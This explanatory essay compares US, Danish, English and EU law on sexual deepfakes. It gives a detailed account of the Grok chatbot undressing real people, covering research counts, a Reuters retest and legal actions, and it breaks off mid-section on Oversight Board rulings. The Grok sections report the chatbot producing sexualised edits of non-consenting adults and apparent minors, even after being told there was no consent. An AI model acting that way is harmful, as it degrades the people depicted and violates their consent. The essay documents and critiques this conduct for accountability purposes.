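US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created one set of federal offences for authentic intimate images and another for "digital forgeries". The offences took effect as soon as the Act became law in May 2025, as Eric Goldman's blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) explains. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that:

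- The defendant knowingly published it through an "interactive computer service", a term that covers most online services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*.
- The image shows an identifiable individual, whom others could recognise by a face, a likeness or some other feature such as a birthmark.
- That person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
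- What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause the person psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Congress took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that broadly requires nudity or sexual conduct, so the offence usually does not cover a fake of a woman in her underwear.

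For authentic images, instead of a lack of consent, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. That condition can't work for a forgery, because there was no private moment. Congress therefore made consent the test for forgeries, defining it as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud and coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication, so a woman who lets her partner generate a nude of her for the two of them is still a victim if he posts it.

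The condition about voluntary exposure fits forgeries less well, because the scene they show never happened. Someone who made a deepfake of an adult performer might argue that she had already shown her body for money. The better answer is that she never exposed what the fake image depicts, but Congress could have made that clearer.

So far this rule centers on the person depicted. The harm can be purely psychological, and that person may suffer it even if no viewer believes the picture. But Congress also put an audience test in the Act's definition. An image is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual.

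### Labelled fakes and obvious drawings

Suppose a man posts a photorealistic nude fake of his former girlfriend and captions it "AI-generated", so everyone who sees it knows that she never posed. The caption gives him a defence to the federal offence if the reasonable person is supposed to look at the whole post, but not if they are supposed to look only at the picture.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's wording favours the prosecution because it requires the depiction to be viewed as a whole, and a caption or embedded provenance record isn't part of the depiction. Large letters printed across the picture are part of it, so they would give a defendant a better argument. A prosecutor could reply that the letters show where the picture came from without making the body look any less real. In 2024 the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act, a related bill that would let victims sue, addressed this problem by specifying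 that a label made no difference, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such provision.

A recognisable nude cartoon of a colleague is not a digital forgery, because it is obviously a drawing. This is true regardless of how cruel it is or how many people in the office see it. The criminal part of the Act therefore does not apply to someone who asks an image model for the same scene in the style of a comic book, although the colleague may feel just as degraded.

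There is a constitutional reason to accept that result. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, relying in part on a jury's finding that readers could not reasonably take it as fact. A ban on every humiliating sexual picture of a real person would conflict with that ruling. The Act's realism test avoids that conflict, but it addresses the harm to a woman whose employer thinks the picture is genuine much better than the harm to one whose colleagues know it is fake and pass it around anyway.

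A fake picture can damage the reputation of the person depicted even when viewers know it is fake. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argued in *Video on Demand* (2021) that a realistic fake can create damaging associations in viewers who don't believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with the bribery video suggest the same, though they tested a confession rather than a sexual image. If either is right, a court that accepted a label as a defence would leave a good deal of harm unpunished.

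### The removal duty and the free-speech objections

The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A valid request includes a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The duty covers public sites and apps that mainly host user-generated content, and those that publish nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. It excludes email and broadband providers.

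The removal duty is broader than the criminal part of the law. It applies to an "intimate visual depiction", without the criminal part's realism test for forgeries, exception for matters of public concern or requirement to show harm. Read literally, it might let someone demand the removal of a nude cartoon of themselves. A platform could answer that the definition of an identifiable individual requires that the person "appears" in the depiction, and that nobody really appears in a drawing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, also describes it as covering "intimate photos or videos".

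Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the duty will lead platforms to delete lawful material. A platform risks penalties if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act shields it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Unlike the similar takedown system in American copyright law, the Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal. A platform with two days to handle thousands of requests has a strong incentive to delete images without checking them, including consensual pornography, news photographs of naked protesters and satirical images of politicians. Donald Trump gave critics more reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself.

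Defenders can point out that the duty covers only intimate images, which leaves most political speech alone, and that the law requires platforms to "reasonably comply", not to be right every time. They also have a strong argument for quick removal, since an image can spread across many sites while a platform waits to hear from both sides. But that argument doesn't justify the lack of an appeal afterwards. Congress could have let posters challenge a removal while the image stayed down, which would have harmed genuine victims little.

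In the United States, the government would have to justify the criminal offence because it singles out speech by its content, and courts don't treat speech as unprotected merely because it is false. Several state supreme courts, including those of Illinois in 2019 and Minnesota in 2020, have upheld laws against sharing authentic intimate images, mainly because such sharing invades privacy. A deepfake reveals nothing private about the person's body, so the government would probably rely instead on something like defamation, since a realistic fake conveys a damaging falsehood about a particular person. That argument works well for fakes that could pass as genuine but is weaker for clearly labelled ones. The government could instead argue that a deepfake takes the person's likeness, which would cover labelled fakes too, but the law would then need some way to protect satire. The exception for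 matters of public concern protects some of it.

Early enforcement of the Act, a law about sharing, has also targeted alleged suppliers of the tools. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the removal duty, began taking complaints on 19 May, and sent warnings to 12 companies the next day. The FTC says that these 12 companies offer "nudify" tools, like the app that the pupils in Almendralejo used, and that it could seek up to $53,088 for each violation, but the warning letters were not formal findings. Federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York also announced two arrests under the Act.

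But the FTC faulted these companies for having no process for requesting removal. A company whose whole business is making fake nude images of people without their consent could apparently satisfy this part of the Act by adding a complaints form and acting on the complaints. By the time anyone complains, the customer already has the picture, and a woman who has never heard of the site won't complain to it.

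The Act also gives victims no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The 2022 law lets people sue over authentic images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled. The new Act may make suing over forgeries harder, because courts could infer from its separate treatment of them that Congress had left them out of the earlier law.

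### Denmark: a right in one's own likeness

In 2025 the Danish government proposed using copyright law to deal with deepfakes. The proposal would forbid publicly sharing a realistic, digitally generated imitation of another person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The ban would also cover non-sexual imitations, and the person imitated would not have to prove harm. The government aimed for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026.

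This treats a face somewhat like property, so a person could object even to a flattering deepfake. The right would last for fifty years after death, as copyright also outlives an author. It would not cover a fake that its maker keeps private, because it forbids only making the imitation available.

The property model seems less suited to sexual images than to an advertiser's copying of an actor's voice. Owners can usually license what they own, and a court that read an old contract broadly might find that a performer had "consented" to uses she had never imagined. The Danish proposal also needs exceptions that ordinary property doesn't. It would permit satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that could seriously harm other people's rights or interests, so this rule too depends partly on what viewers believe.

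### Making: the offence in England and Wales

Unlike American federal law and the Danish proposal, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers a man who generates a nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. The prosecution need not prove that the maker shared the image, meant to share it or caused any harm.

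Parliament passed the offence in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the controversy over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). An earlier government draft, which the Society of Conservative Lawyers reproduces, had covered "sexual" images and made the creator's purpose part of the offence. The purpose requirement was later dropped, so someone who makes an image as a joke or to test the software now commits the same offence as someone who makes it for sexual pleasure.

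Consent works differently here than in the American Act. Parliament did not define it in detail. A defendant who claims he believed the person depicted had consented must have had reasonable grounds, and the court considers any steps he took to find out. Someone who never asked will struggle to meet that standard. A person can also give general consent that covers many images. A defendant who had no consent can still avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, a phrase so open that ministers must review how it works within two years.

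The law applies even if nobody else sees the image, but a purported intimate image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film, so a pencil sketch or cartoon is not covered. Because the test is what the picture looks like, not whether anybody would be fooled, it leaves less room than the American definition for arguing that a label exempts an image. Cropping or brightening an intimate photograph doesn't count as creating one if the result reveals nothing intimate that the original did not.

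Applied to a nude picture of a real, identifiable adult who has not consented, these rules give quite different results:

| Picture | US federal offence | Danish proposal | Creation offence in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic fake, posted with no notice | Yes, with harm or intent to harm | Yes | Yes |
| The same fake, posted with an "AI-generated" caption | Probably, with harm or intent to harm | Probably | Yes |
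| Recognisable cartoon, posted | No | No | No |
| Photorealistic fake that the maker never shares | No | No | Yes |

A separate offence covers requests. Anyone who asks somebody in an online forum to make the picture is guilty even if nobody makes it, wherever in the world that person is. Parliament seems to have had human recipients in mind, because the Act refers to requests directed or made available to "persons". A user who types a prompt into an image model and gets a picture has probably created it. If the model refuses, the user may have committed no offence, because there is no picture and it is doubtful that a prompt to a machine is a request to a person.

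The maximum penalty for making or requesting a sexual deepfake is currently six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Minor offences in England normally have a six-month limit for bringing charges, but here prosecutors have up to three years from the offence, as long as they act within six months of getting enough evidence. The longer limit helps only people who eventually discover the image. The domestic-abuse charity Refuge welcomed the offence but called conviction rates for intimate image abuse "woefully low". IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, data held by platforms and international borders hinder investigations.

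### Is anyone wronged by an image nobody else sees?

The creation offence assumes that making the image can be wrong even if it is never shared. Carl Öhman showed how hard this is to defend in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), the source of the undiscoverable deepfake example that Kirkpatrick later took up. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent, even in private, but that a private sexual fantasy about a real person is usually permissible. Yet both can draw on the same public photographs, have an audience of one and leave the person's life unaffected. Anyone who condemns the deepfake but excuses the fantasy has to find a difference between them.

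Öhman answers that the difference disappears only if we look at each act in isolation. Deepfake pornography is a social practice that mostly targets women and helps to degrade them, and a judgment that ignores this leaves out what makes it wrong. A label would not help, because viewers often know the pornography is fake. The argument also applies to private images, but only indirectly. It identifies what is wrong with the practice but gives the woman depicted little complaint of her own, and it is unclear what a truly secret image adds to the practice. The argument also seems to make a deepfake of a man less wrong, which some people will accept and others will take as a sign that the argument is incomplete.

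In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person depicted would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and why someone made it. She thinks the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is using a person's digital image or voice to portray them in ways they would object to. She argues that people should have a moral right to protection against such manipulation because face and voice are so closely tied to identity.

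This account deals well with the labelled fake, since the woman can object to the portrayal whatever viewers believe. It is less decisive about the private fake, because if identity is partly a matter of how other people see us, a picture that no one else sees does not affect that part of it. De Ruiter could say that the maker has still used the woman's face against her will, but that objection rests on control over the face, which is roughly Kirkpatrick's view. Kirkpatrick's argument is therefore the one that applies most directly to an image that is both private and labelled.

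In *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing a sexual deepfake of someone violates that person's right not to have others tamper with their social identity. They find private creation worrying but doubt that it is inherently wrong. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Regina Rini and Leah Cohen point out that the victim of a public fake may have to deny it, and so discuss something she would rather not discuss. Clearly labelling the fake spares her some of this. Both arguments mainly concern publication, so they support the American choice to punish publication better than the English choice to punish making.

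Marco Viola and Cristina Voto are more optimistic in *Designed to Abuse?* (2023). They suggest that as deepfakes become common, photographic images will lose their special hold on us, and people will lose interest in spreading intimate ones. That could happen, but the market for nudification apps is evidence against it, because customers order nudes they know are synthetic.

The English offence also has a more practical defence, which does not depend on a secret image wronging anybody. Unlike the picture in Öhman's example, a real picture may not stay secret. A phone gets stolen, a relationship ends, or the maker shows a friend. Making a photorealistic nude therefore imposes a risk on the woman in it without her consent, which a private fantasy does not. The law often punishes people for imposing serious risks before any harm results. The maker can also use the picture to threaten her. Even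 the American Act punishes such threats, with up to 18 months in prison for threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to intimidate or extort.

That seems to me the wrong test for a diary, and critics could fairly say that a private sexual diary might leak too. A leaked diary differs from a leaked picture in degree, because a stranger who reads it does not see what looks like a photograph. A label gives the woman little protection against a leak, because anyone who passes the picture on can crop the label out. I think the risk of a leak is enough to justify a modest offence, but it does not show that a man who keeps the picture perfectly hidden has wronged her.

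### Supplying: bans on nudification tools

Banning the tool removes the need to catch each user. Since 29 June 2026, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is three years, six times the current maximum for making an image. Company directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are personally liable.

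The clause does not require a particular victim. Hanson and Levitt (2026) say in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it covers these generators whether people use them for consensual or nonconsensual images. To use the defence, suppliers must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. An app that let adult performers generate pictures of themselves would need a reliable way to check that the face in an uploaded photograph belonged to the customer or to someone who had agreed.

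How the Act treats multi-purpose models is less clear. In January 2026, before the government published the clause, the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that it would target tools designed "solely or principally" for nonconsensual images and would not include general-purpose tools (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). The Act does not contain that phrase. Its test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for use as a generator of intimate images.

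An ordinary image model with working safeguards should pass easily. A general model whose maker advertises an undressing feature probably would not, even if most customers use it for other things. The difficult case is a company that doesn't advertise such a feature but knows that many users undress people with its model and does little to stop them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police from 15 October, but the guidance is non-statutory, and courts will have to decide how much a supplier's knowledge counts.

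Someone who retrains a downloadable general-purpose model to undress people in images is clearly covered by the offence, because they have adapted it for that use. The original developer probably isn't, unless the circumstances suggest that the model was meant for that use. A site that unknowingly hosts the adapted version has a defence if it removes the file promptly after finding out.

The EU has put more of the burden on general-purpose systems. On 7 May 2026 its negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act, its main AI law, to ban systems intended to generate CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The agreement also bans putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and it gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Tech Jack Solutions presents the agreement as a parallel to the American rules. Under it, a general-purpose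 system can be in breach simply because it lacks safeguards, whereas in England a supplier's safeguards matter mainly as a defence, once prosecutors have shown what the tool is for.

In the United States, Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A ban on a tool is harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing a particular forgery, because the same software can also make lawful images. Such a law would be more likely to survive if it were tied closely to real people who have not consented.

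British legislators have also given platforms new duties. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a duty to remove images within 48 hours, like the American one, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that companies must also prevent people from uploading them again.

A provider can't satisfy all these rules by labelling its output, and it can rarely verify consent. The safest policy is to refuse any photorealistic intimate image of a real adult, even when the user claims to be the person in the photograph, because that claim may be false. This blocks some lawful requests, but fewer than a ban on all nudity would. A test of this policy has to change only whether the person is real. If a model refuses both an uploaded photograph of a real woman and a description of an invented one, the result shows how it handles nudity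 but very little about how it protects people.

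## Grok's undressing of real people, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let all users of X, his social network, generate and edit pictures through its chatbot, Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered version in the thread. Soon people were asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. According to The Decoder, the flood of such requests began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

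On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content without people's consent. Some of the pictures showed minors in minimal clothing. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out that these appeared to break xAI's own acceptable use policy, which prohibited sexualising children. But most of the people in the pictures looked like adults, whom that rule did not cover.

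### Why a nudity filter misses the problem

Many of the pictures contained no nudity. An output classifier that looks for exposed genitals or breasts will pass a picture of a woman in a bikini, which is the right result if she is modelling swimwear or doesn't exist. The same picture is objectionable if a user made it from a colleague's office portrait without asking her. A filter that blocked every bikini would also block a swimwear shop's pictures.

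Grok had the original photograph as well as the finished image, so a safeguard could have checked whether the edit removed clothing. X also knew who had posted the photograph and who was asking for the change. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found that 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post.

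These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot, and the author of a post isn't always the person in the photograph. Still, a request to undress someone in another user's picture is good evidence that nobody asked the person pictured for consent. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and strangers replied asking for sexualised versions. The teenagers had agreed only to the edit they requested, so a system that treated their request as general permission would have been badly wrong about consent.

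### What the researchers counted

Bouchaud's study, for the research group AI Forensics, also covered 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between 25 December and 1 January. About 8,500 users had requested them, and Bouchaud did not select them by subject. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each image, recording whether it showed a person, how old that person looked, whether they presented as a man or a woman, whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. The main results were:

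- 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women.
- 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- 6% showed a public figure. Gemini identified more than 350 of them, about a third of whom were political figures.

The 2% figure includes fully dressed people and apparent eighteen-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. They make up only 0.15% of the sample, but they are a serious failure for a product that banned such images outright.

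Gemini's labels could be wrong, so Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions for clothing and gender. A sample that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can confirm that roughly half the images showed minimal attire. But it would contain only about two apparent minors, too few to show much about how well Gemini judged age. Bouchaud does not claim that the results apply beyond the data, which came from what was still public on 2 January.

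A bigger limitation is that Gemini did not classify the images by whether the person was real, had agreed to the picture, or had worn more in the original. The 53% may include invented people and users who requested pictures of themselves, and it leaves out pictures that humiliated people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud's data on replies and the small share of public figures suggest that many of the women were ordinary X users. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January. It also found everyday users among the women, alongside influencers, musicians and actresses, but nobody counted the images made without consent.

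The best-known estimate of Grok's sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that used AI to help label 20,000 images. It classed 65% as sexualised, and 101 images, or 0.5%, as sexualised pictures of likely children. It then applied these shares to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made over eleven days, which gave about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of likely children. AFP noted that the group did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them.

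Later writers have sometimes treated the estimate as a count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. That number is extrapolated from 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Depending on the country, a sexualised picture of someone who looks like a child may also not meet the legal definition of CSAM. The episode is still serious, since the 30 images that Bouchaud found by hand came from only a small sample of one week's output.

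### The January restrictions

Musk at first put responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. That treats Grok as a neutral tool, although its own account was publishing the pictures.

On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* points out that subscribers would be easier to trace because the company had their names and payment details. The change might therefore have deterred some people, but it did not place the harm in the output, the woman depicted or the viewers, because anyone who paid could still get the same picture of the same woman. Downing Street called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". Lawmakers and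 victims quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, called it "not effective", and people could still use Grok's separate app and website without paying.

On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The ban also applied to subscribers, according to DW. The rule was person-based because it depended on whether the person depicted was real. Grok did not have to find out whether that person had consented, because the rule banned the edit either way. This would also stop a woman from using Grok to see herself in a swimsuit, but that is a small harm compared with letting strangers make such images of her.

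In the same announcement, X said it would block users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever that was illegal, as The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports. This left the question of harm to local law. The block depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a woman in London if the person altering her photograph is somewhere with no such law. X didn't say which jurisdictions the block would cover.

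These measures, or others X had already introduced, had a clear effect on the public account. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Since that was on or before the day of the announcement, X had probably begun tightening its filters earlier. But The New York Times found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, though it mostly ignored requests for bikinis. X's rule was about real people, but its safeguards seem to have worked more like a ban on particular garments.

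The restrictions were much weaker outside X. AI Forensics reported that people could use Grok's website and app to make far more explicit images, including full nudity. TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026) describes tests in which reporters with a free account could still make a revealing picture of a person in the app with a plain request on the evening of the announcement. Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, but hacking doesn't fit the reporters' tests.

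In practice, Grok was strictest where other people would see the result. That makes sense if the harm begins with publication, which is roughly the view behind the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. It is harder to reconcile with X's stated rule about real people, because a woman whose photograph someone undresses in a private app is also a real person.

### Reuters' retest

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain tested the chatbot after the new curbs. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In the scenarios they invented, the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

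Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the Reuters reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not determine why the rate fell from 82% to 67%, and with so few prompts, chance could explain the drop.

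The reporters told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, which an image alone cannot show, and it still complied most of the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical requests, so Grok's failures were not due to a limit of the technology.

But the reporters describe no matching prompts in which the subject had agreed. The test shows that telling Grok that the subject had not consented often failed to stop it, but without that comparison it can't show whether the statement had any effect. It also can't show whether the rival chatbots refused because consent was missing or would have refused any such edit.

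When Grok did not comply, it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, it gave an error message, did not respond, or produced a picture of a different person, apparently an invented one. Substituting another person may have been an accident, but it protects the person in the photograph, so testers have to compare faces as well as clothing.

Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce them. Therefore, most of these pictures would probably fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even if a reporter had posted them to humiliate a colleague.

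### Ofcom: the people in the pictures and the children who might see them

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. It examined whether X had assessed and reduced the risk that people in Britain would see nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM, whether X removed such images quickly, and whether its age checks kept under-18s away from pornography.

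The first strand concerns illegal images of real people, and the second concerns children as viewers. The same picture can be relevant to both, but the remedies differ. Sharing a fake nude of a woman without her consent is illegal whoever sees it, and an age check does not protect her. Adults may lawfully share pornography that the performers agreed to make, so for that material an age check is the main protection for children.

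On 3 February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's pictures mainly when users can share them with each other or find them through a search. If a chatbot makes a picture for one person, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, and the provider must then check the user's age. For private images, the Act therefore protects children who might see them but not the woman whose photograph the user uploaded. The English creation offence now fills part of that gap.

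In October Ofcom narrowed the case by no longer pursuing the duties about content harmful to children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), users who had not proved they were adults had been able to reach age-gated pornography under certain conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it once Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on these duties and said it might return to them if new information came to light.

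The rest of the investigation covers illegal content and X's reporting and complaints systems, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X could resolve the concern about young viewers by changing who could open the pornography. The illegal images are harder to resolve because Ofcom has to judge whether X did enough to prevent and remove them, and a later fix does not determine whether X broke the law in January. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue provisional findings and let X respond. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026 and had announced no decision by early December.

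### The EU and the American states

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had still not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote about the investigation on 3 December, the week the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Their sections on protecting minors mostly covered age checks and children's access to the platform, and X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X focused on what children might see and paid too little attention to what other users might do with children's photographs. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform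 could add a risky chatbot and leave it out of its safety reports.

California acted early but has also announced no outcome. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January. On 16 January he demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In February his office told Reuters that the investigation was "still very much underway". Barmann had seen no update by 23 November (*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026).

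On that day Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting the safeguards meant to protect consumers "from exposure" to harmful sexualised imagery. Virginia also says that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

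Consumer law deals indirectly with the wrong done to the people in the pictures. It protects customers from misleading companies, so a woman who has never used X fits into it awkwardly. But it may make Virginia's case easier to prove, because the state can concentrate on what the companies promised and what their product did, without establishing for each picture that the woman had refused or that a bikini counts as intimate. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be settled at trial.

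The company, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" whether real or AI-generated. It said that neither such content nor "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had a place on X or in Grok. It also said that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. The reply was much fuller than the "Legacy Media Lies" that xAI sent Reuters in the winter. But the word "explicit" leaves a gap, because many of the pictures that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis.

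### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has sued xAI as a depicted person. On 6 January she condemned the use of AI to undress women in images without their consent. From about 11 January, users asked Grok for such images of her, and the next day she posted that she had not consented. She filed her claim at the High Court in London in June. Computer Weekly calls it the first in English law against the generation of deepfakes. Her lawyers set out the details in July, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

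Asato relies on data protection law and on misuse of private information, a civil wrong that English courts developed to protect privacy. Data protection law suits the Grok episode well because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whatever she is wearing. A company that processes it needs a lawful basis even if the result contains no nudity and only one user sees it. Asato's lawyers also cite the rules on sensitive data, the right to object, and building data protection into a product's design. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on similar grounds in February.

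xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the claim, and it did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It could argue that a fabricated picture reveals nothing private about Asato. That objection is weaker in England than it sounds, since the Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that what matters is whether information is private, not whether it is true. xAI could also say that users, not the company, decided to make the pictures. Asato's lawyers answer that xAI was responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published. They add that one video of her, built from a television interview, contained sexualised elements that no user had requested. If they can prove that, Musk's talk of "user requests" explains only part of what happened.

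The claim also invokes the English creation offence, although users began making the images Asato describes before it came into force.

Much of the argument is about Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Asato's lawyers allege that xAI told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". In a story about invented adults, that permission wrongs nobody depicted, and novelists may well want it. It becomes a problem when it also covers edits to photographs, because it separates adults from children but not real adults from fictional ones. Assuming good intent doesn't protect the person in the photograph, since a man who means no harm can still use a woman's face without asking her.

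Virginia's lawyers rely on the same instructions. They say that xAI, in its published materials, also told Grok that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. That is true of the words, but it is a poor default when a user has uploaded a photograph of someone who may be fifteen. The published wording does not show how Grok handled any particular picture, because xAI could also have used separate filters, though Asato's lawyers allege that it had weakened those too.

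Besides damages, Asato wants an order that xAI delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data. The Jerusalem Post quotes her law firm, AWO, as calling the case one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system. The ban on generating images of her could be awkward to carry out, because Grok would have to recognise her. xAI might therefore need to keep a record of her face, which is the kind of data she wants it to stop using. A rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would avoid this problem and also protect people who cannot afford to sue.

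## Two Oversight Board rulings that changed the question Meta's moderators ask

Besides regulators and courts, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, answers to the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its decisions about individual posts, usually after a user appeals. Meta funds the Board, but the Board operates independently, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Ordered To Clean Up AI-Generated Porn By Oversight Board*. The Board's ruling on whether a post stays up is binding, and Meta must consider applying it to identical posts in a similar context. Meta must also respond to the Board's recommendations for changing Meta's rules, but it does not have to adopt them. The Oversight Board (2026) counted 73 recommendations that were still "in progress" in May 2026.

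The two 2024 rulings on manipulated media matter mainly for their recommendations. In the first, the Board told Meta to focus less on how a video was made and more on the harm it could do. In the second, it told Meta to ask whether the woman in a sexual fake had consented, instead of whether the fake was "derogatory". Meta adopted most of the first recommendation but rather little of the second.

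### A looped clip of President Biden

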